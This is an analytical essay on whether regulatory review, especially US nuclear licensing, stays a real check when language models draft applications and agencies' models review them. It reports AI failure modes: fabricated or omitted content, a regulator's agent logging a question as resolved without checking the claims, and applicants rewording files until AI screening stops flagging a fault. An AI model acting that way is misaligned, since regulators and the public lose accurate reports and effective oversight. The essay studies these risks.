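# Does regulatory review still check anything when machines write and read the paperwork?

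## What a regulatory review is for, and who now writes and reads the file

Regulatory review is the process in which a public body examines a proposed activity before deciding whether to allow it. Governments require such reviews for activities that can harm other people, such as running a nuclear reactor, selling a new drug or putting up a block of flats. A permit is official permission for one project, such as a building on a particular plot, while a licence covers an activity over time, under conditions the holder must meet. In practice the two words overlap. The applicant is the person or company asking for permission. The regulator is the public body that grants or refuses it and, in many fields, then supervises the holder. The file consists of the documents in which the applicant makes its case and the questions and answers that follow during the review.

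For most of the history of these reviews, people wrote the file and other people read it. Language models now do part of both jobs. A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and produces new text in response to a written request, or prompt. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as document search, to carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one.

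### One application from drafting to decision

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a maximum power level for every commercial reactor in the country. An owner who wants more electricity from a reactor can apply for an increase in that maximum, called a power uprate. US regulators have granted uprates since the 1970s, adding about 8 gigawatts in total, roughly the output of eight large reactors. Suppose an owner wants to raise one reactor's power by 15 per cent.

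The owner's engineers begin by recalculating how the plant would behave in normal running and in accidents, because more power means more heat in the fuel and more heat to remove after a shutdown. They then write a licence amendment request, the formal application to change a licence, and revise the plant's technical specifications, which set binding limits on its operation. Language models can already write at this stage. Idaho National Laboratory (2026), a US government research centre, is working on the hypothesis that they can speed up the drafting by interpreting the technical specifications, earlier requests and other plant documents.

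The most detailed public demonstration concerned a new reactor design rather than an uprate. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, had turned a preliminary safety analysis into 208 pages of an NRC licence application in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. In Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), a department spokesperson said the expert who reviewed the pages found them "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue that others will revise. The spokesperson also said that the tool needed work on telling a parameter's safety limit from its normal operating range. Confusing the two would be an especially serious error in an uprate application, because an uprate typically moves the operating range closer to the limit.

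The owner usually talks to NRC staff before submitting the application. A project manager at the agency then does an acceptance review to check whether the application has all its required parts. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, the NRC branch chief Nakanishi describes how staff can use SimplifAI, the agency's own language model tool, at this stage. The tool writes a one-page summary in plain language of what the owner wants to change and why, and it can help the project manager look for missing parts. Staff can also have it sort each technical section into one of three bins, with reasons, under the agency's guidance for graded reviews, which give some subjects a closer look than others. Nakanishi lists this sorting among the project manager's uses of the tool and calls the tool useful for routine, administrative tasks. The sorting seems less routine than the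 summary, since an engineer may give a section too little attention if it is in the wrong bin.

The detailed technical review comes next. NRC guidance divides a power uprate into about 120 technical areas, shared among 17 branches of specialists. According to Nakanishi, a model can help these specialists by comparing the application with earlier ones, checking it against questions the agency asked in past reviews, pulling out the relevant parts of the plant's existing licence documents, and supplying templates for the written evaluation. Staff are trying out prompts on live applications.

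When reviewers cannot settle a point from the application, the agency sends a request for additional information (RAI), a formal written question that the applicant must answer on the record. Meanwhile the staff draft the safety evaluation, the agency's written reasoning on whether the change is safe, and leave gaps for the answers. Even small discrepancies can prompt an RAI. Mandelli, a researcher at the Idaho laboratory, points out that a figure such as the reactor's rated thermal power must be identical throughout a safety report, and that any mismatch brings a question and a delay. The owner's staff can give the question and the plant's documents to a language model and send back the answer it drafts. By then, one model may have written both the faulty passage and its correction, and another may have flagged the error. A review is a machine-to-machine exchange when one model drafts what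 the applicant sends and another reads it or drafts the reply.

Once the owner's answers supply the missing information, the NRC issues its final safety evaluation, and an official grants or refuses the amendment. The agency aims to finish in under twelve months. A model can write at this last stage too. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by the NRC's chief AI officer, Flanders, lists generating first drafts among the agency's uses of AI. A person still makes the decision, and Nakanishi insists that the tool must always be an aid, with a human in the loop.

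### Four things a file does

The file gives the agency information. An owner knows its plant far better than the regulator does, and the application is the main way that knowledge reaches the people who decide. For this purpose, it matters little who wrote a sentence as long as it is true. Mandelli warns that a model working without the applicant's source documents may state plausible falsehoods, cite standards or values that appear nowhere in the evidence, or omit a required topic without warning. Omissions are probably the hardest of these errors to notice, because there is nothing on the page to question.

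The file also commits the applicant to what it says. If an owner states that a cooling pump delivers a certain flow, the agency can send an inspector to measure the flow and act if the pump falls short. A federal rule requires applicants to give the NRC information that is complete and accurate in every material respect. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, a critique from a US research organisation, treats this commitment as central to licensing and says that operators must both show that they will control the risks of their operations and take responsibility for those risks. A company is equally bound by a claim whether a model or its chief engineer wrote it, but it may be less aware of what it has promised if nobody on its staff worked the claim out.

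The work of getting a project through review also screens applicants. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewing an advanced reactor design routinely takes more than three years and costs the regulator and the applicant hundreds of millions of dollars in labour between them. Such costs turn away people who do not want to study the rules or who suspect that their project would fail. They also turn away sound projects with little money behind them, so the screen is useful only if it stops more bad projects than good ones. Cheaper drafting weakens the screen whether or not it is useful. How much it does so is less clear than the Gordian figures suggest, because that tool converted an analysis that engineers had already done. It cut four to six weeks of work to a day, but that work was writing, and the calculations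 still cost as much as before.

Finally, the file is a record for courts, legislators, neighbours and later inspectors. US law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Opponents often challenge the result in court, where judges look at what information the agency had and how it reasoned. *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, a note from the US law firm Beveridge & Diamond, advises companies to make sure this record contains enough data, and enough explanation of the human decision-making, to survive a judge's scrutiny.

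AI tools now use the record too. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) describes a model from the company Atomic Canyon that draws on more than 50 million pages of NRC documents, and Gordian had access to the NRC's document database when it wrote its 208 pages. Applicants' and the agency's tools will draw on the files accepted today to draft and review later ones, so an error in an accepted file may spread further than it once did.

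### When a review is a check

A review is a check if an unsound application is less likely to win approval than a sound one. An unsound application is one for a project that would break the rules or cause the harm that the rules exist to prevent. A badly written application for a safe plant is therefore sound, and a polished application for a dangerous plant is unsound. In symbols, a review is a check when

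P(approval | unsound) < P(approval | sound)

and the wider the gap between the two probabilities, the stronger the check. Where they are equal, the review may take years and still have no bearing on which projects are safe.

A review can open this gap through detection or deterrence. In detection, reviewers find a fault in the file and then refuse the application or make the applicant correct the project. In deterrence, applicants fix faults or drop bad projects before they file, because they expect reviewers to find the faults. Measuring deterrence fully requires counting from the projects that applicants have in mind, because the deterred faults are gone by the time the files reach the agency.

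An invented example shows the difference. Two agencies each face 1,000 projects, 50 of which are unsound when their owners begin work. The quiet agency asks few questions and refuses almost nobody. The busy agency sends an average of 20 questions per file.

| | Quiet agency | Busy agency |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound projects that owners fix before filing | 40 | 0 |
| Unsound projects that owners drop before filing | 5 | 0 |
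| Files the agency receives | 995 | 1,000 |
| Questions it sends | 200 | 20,000 |
| Files it refuses | 3 | 20 |
| Sound projects it approves | 950 of 950 (100%) | 931 of 950 (98%) |
| Unsound projects it approves with the fault still there | 2 of 50 (4%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |

Reviewers at the quiet agency know where projects of this kind go wrong, and applicants are aware of this, so only five owners submit a faulty project. Reviewers catch three of them. Of the 50 faulty projects, 48 never go ahead in their original form, though an outsider who saw three refusals in 995 files would probably call the agency a rubber stamp.

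The busy agency's review is not a check at all, although it looks far stricter, because sound and unsound projects have the same 98 per cent chance of approval. Its 20,000 questions concern missing annexes, page formats and figures that do not match, and applicants answer them by patching the text without changing their projects. The 20 refusals fall on owners who miss a deadline, 19 with sound projects and one with an unsound project. The questions would have some value if answering them led even a few owners to redesign their projects, so the number of questions does not show whether a review works unless one also knows what happened to the projects afterwards.

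The quiet agency may also be getting too much credit. Insurers, lenders and the engineers' own standards would have fixed some of the faults without any review. If they would have fixed 30 of the 50, then 20 bad projects would have gone ahead without the agency, and review cut that number to two. That is still a strong check, but no agency can work out the figure of 20 from its own files. It needs a comparison with places or periods that had no such review.

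Language models can affect detection and deterrence separately. A model that reads every page may find faults that a tired person would miss, or may miss faults that a specialist would spot at once. The effect on deterrence depends on what applicants do when they expect a machine to read their file. In *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, a law firm's account of a conference on food and drug law, Turow (2026) reports that US drug regulators told companies to expect the agency to apply AI to their submissions. Turow advises companies to run their files through AI first and deal with whatever it is likely to flag. If a company finds a gap in its safety data this way and fills it, the review has deterred a fault. If the company instead rewords the paragraph until the software stops flagging it, the agency might receive a file that looks just as clean, but the fault is still there and is now harder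 to see.

### Where both sides already use models

In nuclear licensing, the NRC has used SimplifAI since August 2025, though most of its other AI uses were still pilots in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). On the applicants' side, Gordian has reached a proof of concept, with a pilot to follow, and Dave and colleagues have proposed a protocol for the applicant's and regulator's agents to deal with each other. In drug approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made Elsa, its in-house language model tool, available to all its staff, while *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) describes commercial software that drafts parts of a company's application to begin human trials. In England, where local councils decide most planning applications, the government announced a tool called Extract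 in June 2025, after trials with a few councils. It turns old planning maps and documents into usable data. For building permits, Stateline's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* found that Honolulu was using a commercial pre-screening tool, Louisville was testing one, and Denver had a five-year contract that its council approved in March 2026. In US environmental review, the Secretary of the Interior ordered wider use of AI in 2025, on condition that a human stays in the loop, and said the department was already seeing faster reviews.

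Some of this will change quickly. In December 2025 the FDA announced plans to extend its use of AI agents to premarket product reviews. But the commissioner who championed the agency's AI programme has since left, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports uncertainty about who now leads it.

The official lists are also a poor guide to how much of any one file a model has read. NRC's *How We Are Using AI* has four entries, two in use and two still in development or acquisition. Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, told FedScoop that many separate uses had been combined into those four entries.

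So far, agencies have mostly measured speed. Sall said in June 2026 that AI was cutting months off nuclear licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The number of months saved does not show whether the shorter reviews are as strong a check as the ones they replaced.

People disagree about how these changes affect the check. Some critics expect officials and applicants to keep going through every step of the review, but with no effect on which projects go ahead or how safe they are. Others reply that most of the exchange of paper was never a check, so little is lost when machines take it over. The agencies and laboratories adopting the tools tend to say that machines can do the clerical work while officials decide. Stephen Streiffer, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which works with Atomic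 Canyon, told Axios, for example, that people would still perform the final validation.

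## The view that the review becomes a ritual

Critics who expect language models to turn regulatory review into a ritual can draw on about fifty years of research on organisations. Sociologists have observed that schools, hospitals and public offices often keep up procedures that have little bearing on their work. They call this decoupling, the separation of an organisation's formal procedures from what it does or from the goal the procedures serve. A review becomes a ritual in this sense when it loses its connection to safety.

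### Why organisations keep procedures that do little

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that so many organisations have the same kinds of departments, programmes and rules because these bring legitimacy, even where they do little to coordinate the work. Funders, courts and the public expect a proper organisation to have certain parts, and an organisation that has them attracts money and trust whether or not the parts help. The rules that come with them are general, while the work is full of particular cases, so following the rules to the letter would often get in the way. Organisations cope by letting the work depart from the rules. They also inspect their own work as little as they can, because inspection would expose the gap. Instead, they rely on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone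 else is doing the job properly.

Suppose a city's building department requires a fire-safety review of every set of plans. An examiner with forty sets to review sees the architect's stamp, assumes that a qualified architect has measured the escape routes, and ticks the box. The architect assumes that the city will catch any mistake. Neither is lying, and every box is ticked, but nobody has measured the escape routes. Meyer and Rowan add that outsiders also avoid looking too closely. A mayor who wants new housing, or a bank that has lent money on it, has little reason to ask whether the examiner checked the plans.

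Some organisations are more prone to this than others. Buyers can inspect a car, so a car maker cannot rely on their trust alone. The results of schools and government offices are much harder to judge, so people have to trust the procedure instead. By this reasoning, building permits fall somewhere in the middle, since an inspector can measure the finished corridor. Reactor licensing is near the most prone end, because severe accidents are so rare that a badly reviewed plant may run for decades without one, and its clean record is therefore very little evidence about the quality of the review.

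### Audits and symbolic compliance

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described a related pattern in auditing. Power traced the spread of audits in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, and linked it to political demands for accountability. Auditors can seldom judge surgery or teaching directly, so they examine the organisation's own system for checking quality, and the organisation learns to build systems that are easy to audit. In the book's subtitle, Power calls the result "rituals of verification". Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, note one of Power's warning signs, that an organisation sets up special units to deal with its auditors. These units keep the audits away from the rest of the work.

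The same thing might happen when an environmental permitting office is audited. The auditors sample fifty files and confirm that each one has a signed checklist, a reply to every public comment and a decision within the deadline, but they don't check whether the approved factories are polluting the river. The office passes, and its staff learn to put their effort into checklists and deadlines.

Software makes this kind of audit much easier to pass, because it can record every document a model read, every question it raised and the minute an official accepted the result. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers critics of the book with a model in which the audit trail helps shape the organisation. If that is right, officials may come to treat what the log records as the review and stop doing work that it doesn't record, such as phoning the plant or taking a second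 look at an odd drawing.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how US employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do, so personnel managers introduced grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations. Courts gradually came to accept these as evidence that an employer was obeying the law. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help to settle what obeying it means. Compliance becomes symbolic when having a procedure counts as obedience, whatever the procedure achieves. In Edelman's account, three conditions favour this: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and professionals who interpret the law for the organisations it covers. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found in *When organizations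 rule* that such procedures and policies became symbols of compliance inside organisations before they influenced judges.

There is some evidence that this harms the people the law protects. In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman analysed a representative sample of federal judges' opinions in employment discrimination cases from the first 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win when judges inferred from the mere presence of such procedures that no discrimination had occurred. The link may not be entirely causal, since a judge who already finds the employer's case convincing may be more willing to cite its policies. Still, we would expect this pattern if judges were accepting the procedure in place of the result.

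The requirement for a "human in the loop" could turn into a procedure of this kind. The Interior Department's order on AI in environmental review includes it, but the phrase alone does not specify how long that person must look or what errors they should be able to spot. An agency could write a policy, appoint an AI officer and have an official click to confirm each machine summary. If neighbours later sued over the approval of a dam, a judge might accept the policy and the click as proof that someone had exercised judgement. All three of Edelman's conditions seem to be present. Lawyers are already advising companies on how much the record should explain about human decision-making.

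### When everyone follows the rules

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In the more familiar kind, a gap between policy and practice, an organisation has a rule and ignores it. In the other, a gap between means and ends, people follow the rule but doing so does little for the goal. They argue that this second kind has become more common and more consequential. Outsiders now press organisations to do what their policies promise, so organisations do it even where nobody knows whether it works.

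Strategic planning at charities is a simple example. Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen non-profit organisations around San Francisco, of which 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some of these 93 did not put their plans into practice. Others planned routinely, but their planning was only loosely connected to the charity's purpose.

Suppose a developer wants to build flats beside a stream, and the council requires a flood assessment. If an officer must read the assessment but reads only the summary, the council's practice doesn't match its policy. Suppose instead that the developer's model drafts an assessment with every required heading. The council's model compares it with the guidance and raises nine queries, the developer's model answers them, and an officer reads the whole exchange and signs. The council has followed all its rules,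 but nobody has visited the stream, and both models used a flood map made before a culvert upstream became blocked.

The gap between means and ends is the one that best fits machine-to-machine exchange, because models are so good at closing the gap between rules and practice. When people skip steps, they usually leave a trace, such as a missing signature or a 200-page report that somebody read in four minutes, and a manager can respond by supervising more closely. A model reads every page, fills in every heading and leaves a record of having done so. A review with models on both sides may therefore follow its own rules more faithfully than one done by people. If that review is a ritual, every step is done and logged but has no connection to safety, and an inspector who compared the log with the rule book would not detect the problem.

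Stricter enforcement could even make matters worse. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) examines voluntary sustainability standards, such as those behind labels on coffee, timber and fish. It is hard to see what distant producers do, and harder still to trace the effects. To prevent cheating, standard-setting bodies write concrete, uniform rules, attach strong incentives to them and spread "best practices". Producers then comply, but uniform rules suit varied local conditions badly, and producers who concentrate on the rules stop using their own judgement about the goal. Bringing practice into line with policy can therefore make the practice less effective at achieving the goal. The paper's argument is conceptual, and the studies it cites on whether such standards help people or the environment report results ranging from positive to negative.

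Permitting agencies could run into the same problem. An agency worried about machine-written files may respond with more detailed templates and automatic completeness tests, which a language model passes easily. The applicant's engineers then have even less reason to think about a hazard that the template leaves out. Wijen suggests designing rules with the whole system in mind, encouraging adopters to make the goal their own, and leaving room for local variation.

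Bromley and Powell also write that organisations in this position develop more complex internal structures, reform themselves continually, and divert resources from their core goals. An agency would be diverting resources in this way if it moved engineers from site visits to running its review software. None of this research dealt with language models or the licensing of hazardous plants, so it can show how and under what conditions a review might become a ritual, but not that any particular review has become one. To show that, the critics need an argument about machine-written files themselves.

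### Writing the safety argument as safety work

The most developed argument of this kind comes from the AI Now Institute, which wants the US government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. Sofia Guerra, an engineer, and Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's head AI scientist, make the argument in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). They argue that producing licensing documents is a means to an end, which is that "those responsible for the risks should understand and control them". They cite a principle of the British nuclear regulator that requires operators to show that they both understand and control a site's hazards.

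In Britain the central document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. To make one, the operator's engineers identify what could go wrong in normal operation and in accidents, compare ways to prevent or contain it, and explain why the chosen design is good enough. The written case records that reasoning. A US applicant does comparable work for its safety analysis report.

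Writing the paperwork can itself make a plant safer. In an invented example, an engineer drafts the claim that a reactor will stay cool if one pump fails, because a second pump will take over. To support the claim, the engineer has to ask what could disable both pumps at once, and finds that they stand in the same basement room, which could flood. The design team moves one of them before the regulator sees the document. Deterrence also works before review, but here the engineer found the fault by working through the claim, without any thought of being caught.

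Suppose a language model drafts the same section. Earlier applications contain many passages about standby pumps, and the model writes a good one, with the right headings and references. The section is complete, but nobody has thought about flooding in the basement. A capable model might well raise that risk, which would make the plant safer no matter who thought of it. Guerra and Khlaaf would still object, because the operator has to run the plant for decades after it gets the licence. They see handing over an organisation's knowledge, sense of ownership and learning from incidents as the opposite of a safety culture, and they link weak safety cultures to past nuclear accidents.

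Guerra and Khlaaf also quote sample prompts from a Microsoft proposal for AI in nuclear licensing. In one, the user asks a model to describe an image from a plant's renewal application. In another, the user asks it to adapt a table from one project for a project in Pennsylvania. They say that anyone who needed this help would not be qualified to work on a nuclear licence. A sales demonstration is weak evidence of how engineers would use the tool, but it does show that the software will answer people who do not understand the question.

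For evidence on safety arguments, Guerra and Khlaaf cite a literature review that Graydon and Lehman wrote for NASA in 2025. Graydon and Lehman found no substantiated evidence that language models can properly generate such arguments. They also found no study of how automation affects the people who supervise it, and warned that the change in those people's role might set them up to fail. They argued that training a model on more safety documents would not solve the problem, because the ability to produce similar-sounding text does not supply new reasons why an argument might be wrong. This last point is weaker than it was, because models have become far more capable since then. Without studies of supervisors, the warning about their role is neither confirmed nor refuted.

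The accuracy figures in *Fission for Algorithms* are out of date. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test of short factual questions on which OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both scored below 50 per cent. Those models answered from memory, while licensing tools search plant documents, and newer models are much better. They also cite an experiment in which experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI tools, and infer that checking a generated application properly would probably take longer than writing one. That experiment used tools from early 2025 and did not test licensing engineers. But Guerra and Khlaaf's main argument does not depend on a high error rate, because a company could submit a file with no false statements and still not understand its own plant.

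### The argument in steps

Put together with the worry about machine readers, the case runs as follows.

1. A regulator should license a hazardous activity only if the people who run it understand its hazards and can control them.
2. Applicants gain much of that understanding by working out the safety argument and writing it down.
3. A language model can produce a complete and convincing file when nobody on the applicant's staff has worked the argument out.
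4. A model that reads the file for the agency tends to miss what the model that wrote it got wrong.
5. Officials who receive fluent drafts and clean machine reports gradually come to sign without examining them.
6. So as models take over both sides of the exchange, an unsound application becomes about as likely to win approval as a sound one, although every step of the review still takes place.

Premise 1 is a norm, and nuclear regulators already accept it. Premise 3 is about what the software can do, and it is probably true or soon will be. The Gordian demonstration only partly supports it, because that tool started from an analysis by engineers.

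Premises 2, 4 and 5 are empirical, and the conclusion depends on all three. If writing does little for understanding, generating the file loses only the occasional discovery. If machine readers do catch machine writers' errors, the review may still detect them even when the applicant has understood little. And an official who still examined the file closely could catch what both models missed. Guerra and Khlaaf concentrate on drafting and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, so premise 4 extends their case to the agency's own tools. That premise depends on the two models' errors being correlated, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same items.

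Guerra and Khlaaf argue for premise 2 from the stated purpose of licensing, and they cite no trial comparing engineers who wrote a safety case with engineers who edited a generated one. The premise is plausible, since many people have found the flaw in an argument only when they tried to write it down, but it is unlikely to apply equally to every page. An engineer learns much less about a reactor by describing the local climate than by working out how its pumps could fail. If understanding is the main concern, a rule against generating the hazard analysis would address most of it, and applicants could still use machines for formatting. The AI Now Institute wants a wider ban because it holds that even tiny errors can compromise nuclear safety thresholds.

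### If paperwork was always ceremonial

The main objection to this view comes from the research behind it. Meyer and Rowan (1977) and Power (1997) described rituals that people performed. If building examiners were ticking boxes long before language models existed, having a model tick them instead removes no protection and saves a good deal of time. Human drafting may not have taught the right people much either. When a consultant wrote the application, the designers could know as little about its contents as if a machine had written it.

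Critics can reply that people carried out the old ceremony. Meyer and Rowan did not think it was fraudulent or empty. They wrote that staff who took part also committed themselves to "making things work out backstage", by coordinating informally in ways that the rules did not provide for. An examiner who ticks the fire-safety box has at least unrolled the plans, and might notice a staircase that ends at a wall and ring the architect, though no procedure requires that call. When one model completes the form and another accepts it, the form is as good as before, but there is no longer a person who might notice the staircase. Khlaaf fears that US policy is heading this way. In the AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, Khlaaf responds to a set of Energy Department slides and says that their claims include the elimination of human intervention.

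People who go through the motions of a review can go back to doing it properly, as long as they still know how. After an accident, or a warning from a colleague, an examiner who has been ticking boxes for years can start measuring the corridor. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) includes a warning that AI may deskill operating, regulatory and research staff. If that happens, an agency might recognise that its review had become a ritual and have nobody left who could do it properly. The loss could be slow, and hard to see because the files would look better every year.

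It also matters whether anyone can answer for what the file says. When a reviewer doubts a figure that an engineer wrote, the agency can ask the engineer where it came from. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that nuclear systems require traceability, a documented history for every component and document, and that commercial models cannot supply one for the human labour and data used to build them. *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a newsletter article, describes the industry's strict accounting for nuclear material and finds no equivalent for the AI that now drafts applications. Developers could close part of this gap by having their tools cite a source document for each claim, though a citation does not show that anyone at the company understood the claim.

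Much of the objection still holds, because the reply applies only to files where somebody used to learn something by writing or notice something by reading. That may be true of almost no files for garden walls or replacement windows, and the critics can admit this without weakening their case much. For a reactor, they have to show that human drafters and reviewers found faults that mattered, and how often.

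## The view that most of the exchange was never a check

Many people who apply for permits, and some who grant them, regard most of the paperwork only as a burden. Applicants look for the right form, repeat facts the agency already has, wait for signatures and answer questions that could not have changed the decision. On this view, a machine can take over all of that without weakening the review.

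### Burden and sludge

The view draws on research into administrative burden, the costs that people bear when they deal with government. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide these costs into three kinds. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a rule or programme exists and what it requires. Compliance costs are the time and money spent on forms, documents and appointments. Psychological costs are the stress, stigma and loss of control that people experience. A family that wants to build a room over its garage bears all three when it works out which permit it needs, pays for drawings, and waits for months without knowing whether anyone has opened the file.

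Herd and Moynihan wrote mainly about voting, health insurance and welfare benefits, where burdens often keep out people who are entitled to help. They also show that a government can take on the burden itself. The US Social Security system collects wage records from employers, so retired workers don't have to prove forty years of earnings. The government checks those earnings at least as well as it could from old payslips.

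Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's paperwork review office from 2009 to 2012, calls excessive friction of this kind sludge. In *Sludge* (2021), he urges agencies to audit their procedures and remove it. But he accepts that some friction is useful, because it can stop fraud or make people pause before a rash decision. A form's length is therefore a poor guide to whether it is sludge. A step in a permit process is pure friction if an unsound application would be just as likely to fail without it.

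Federal agencies estimate how long their paperwork takes. Dave and colleagues cite a tally of these estimates by the American Action Forum, a think tank, which came to 12.1 billion hours a year as of September 2024. That is roughly the working year of six million people, and at average wages the time is worth $426.5 billion. The total covers every federal form, including tax returns and benefit claims, so permits account for only part of it. It suggests what governments could save if a large share of those hours were friction, but it can't show how large that share is because it counts useful hours along with wasted ones.

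NuScale, a US company that designs small nuclear reactors, spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on the application to certify its design, and the review produced more than 4,000 requests for additional information (RAIs). An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who wants a single number from an applicant may have to draft a formal question, get a branch chief to review it, and send it through a senior office. The company then files a written reply. Each cycle typically takes 60 to 90 days, even if someone at the company could have given the number over the phone.

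### How the Regulatory Context Protocol works

Dave and colleagues at Argonne and Idaho, two US government laboratories, published a proposal in June 2026 to remove this delay. Their Regulatory Context Protocol is a set of rules for messages between an applicant's AI agent and a regulator's. They argue that if each side only bought its own AI tools, both would draft faster but still have to send everything through the slow formal channel.

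Suppose a reviewer wants to know the flow rate of a standby pump. Under the protocol, each organisation keeps its documents in a private zone. The applicant's zone holds design data and trade secrets, while the regulator's holds precedents and internal deliberations. Each side has an agent that can search only its own zone. The agents first swap identity records listing whom each one works for, which cases it may act on and whom it should alert when a decision needs a human.

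The regulator's agent then requests the flow rate. Every message must be one of a fixed set of types, such as an information request or a formal RAI, and it cites the regulation behind the question. The sender also labels it public, proprietary or one of two more restricted categories, and signs it with a cryptographic key so that others can confirm where it came from.

A neutral server, called the host, passes the message on and writes it into a shared record, which is also the docket, the official file of the case. The record is append-only, so both sides can add to it but neither can change or delete an earlier entry. Each stored item has a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so any later alteration would be obvious. The agents have no other channel, so they can't talk off the record.

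The applicant's agent looks up the flow rate and replies. For binding statements, the protocol requires a chain of citations back to a source, such as a regulation or a controlled engineering document. A person must write any statement that the agent cannot support this way. The record can prove that nobody has altered a statement, but not that the statement was true, and Dave and colleagues note that a hallucination becomes permanent once it is signed.

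If the reply settles the question, the exchange ends. The agents can continue this light exchange for several rounds without anyone's approval, although staff can watch it live and step in. If the replies reveal a substantive gap in compliance, the regulator's agent drafts a formal RAI, which the software holds until a named official signs it. An official who disagrees can reject the draft and give reasons. Anything else with legal force also needs a person's signature, including the company's submission of its application or proprietary design data and the agency's release of its safety evaluation.

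This arrangement could make a review stricter. A reviewer who expects to wait three months for an answer may let a small doubt go. If the answer comes back in a minute, the reviewer has much less reason to do so, and some small doubts turn out to be serious.

### Two minutes of questions

Dave and colleagues tested the protocol in a mock review of an invented application to use PRO-AID, Argonne software that diagnoses equipment faults, on a system that purifies liquid sodium. The application proposed three virtual sensors, which are programs that estimate a quantity from other measurements.

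In the light exchange, the regulator's agent asked for the settings of the statistical test that detects when a reading has drifted. The applicant's agent gave a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a 1 per cent chance of missing a fault, and a moving window of 100 readings taken one second apart. The regulator's agent then asked how quickly the software would detect realistic faults, and whether the company had tested the settings against them. The applicant's agent replied that the software would detect a slowly clogging filter in about five minutes and a failing pump in two minutes, and that in 10,000 simulated runs the false alarm rate was 0.8 per cent and the rate of missed faults 0.6 per cent. The matter was logged as resolved after these two rounds, which took less than two minutes in total.

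A separate thread about the same software ended differently. The regulator's agent asked how the company had verified and validated the programs, and the applicant's agent mentioned in its reply that formal documents were still under revision. When the regulator's agent asked for the test results, the applicant's agent admitted that the formal test reports were incomplete and that the preliminary results had not had an independent quality review. The regulator's agent drafted an RAI for the missing documents and noted in it that two requests had not produced them. The demonstration stops when a human reviewer confirms the question, because people would have to do the engineering work needed to answer it.

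The agent that drafted this RAI did what a careful reviewer would do. In the light exchange, however, the regulator's agent accepted the applicant's validation figures without requesting the report behind them, which the applicant's agent had offered, or asking whether anyone independent had reviewed it. One thread covers the alarm settings and the other the sensor models, so the answers do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a reviewer who had seen the formal thread would probably want to reopen the light exchange.

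The light exchange also left a more basic question unasked. The applicant's agent said the settings would keep false alarms below one a day. At one reading a second, a day contains 864 windows of 100 readings, so if the software makes one decision per window, a 1 per cent false alarm rate means eight or nine false alarms a day. There may be a good explanation, such as a rule that several alarms must occur in a row before the software alerts anyone. But the regulator's agent never asked for one, and the official record would show the question as settled.

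### Where the projected savings come from

To estimate the effect on a full design review, Dave and colleagues assume 4,000 questions and sort them into four difficulty tiers. They price human work at $250 an hour, a blend of the NRC's rate and the applicant's. The table shows their moderate scenario.

| Tier | Share of questions | Hours per question | Human work removed | Cost now | Cost with the protocol |
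|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 12% | 2 | 95% | $0.2m | under $0.1m |
| Standard | 24% | 12 | 85% | $2.9m | $0.5m |
| Complex | 57% | 120 | 72% | $68.4m | $19.6m |
| Novel | 7% | 240 | 55% | $17.5m | $8.0m |
| Total | 100% | 89 on average | | $89m | $28m |

Most of the money is in the complex tier, which has 2,280 questions. At 120 hours each, they take 273,600 hours and cost $68.4 million. If agents remove 72 per cent of that work, the remaining 76,608 hours cost about $19.2 million. Computing adds $200 a question, or roughly $0.5 million, for a total of $19.6 million. This saves $48.8 million, four-fifths of the saving for the whole review.

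The 72 per cent is the paper's estimate, within a range from 53 to 80. The range is based on research on consultants and programmers who worked faster with AI, a consulting firm's figures on business processes, and a McKinsey forecast. None of this evidence comes from people answering a nuclear regulator's questions. The paper defines a complex question as one that needs deep engineering analysis across several branches, such as a fresh calculation of how coolant behaves in an accident. The model shows what a review would cost if agents could do 72 per cent of that work, but the mock review did not test whether they can.

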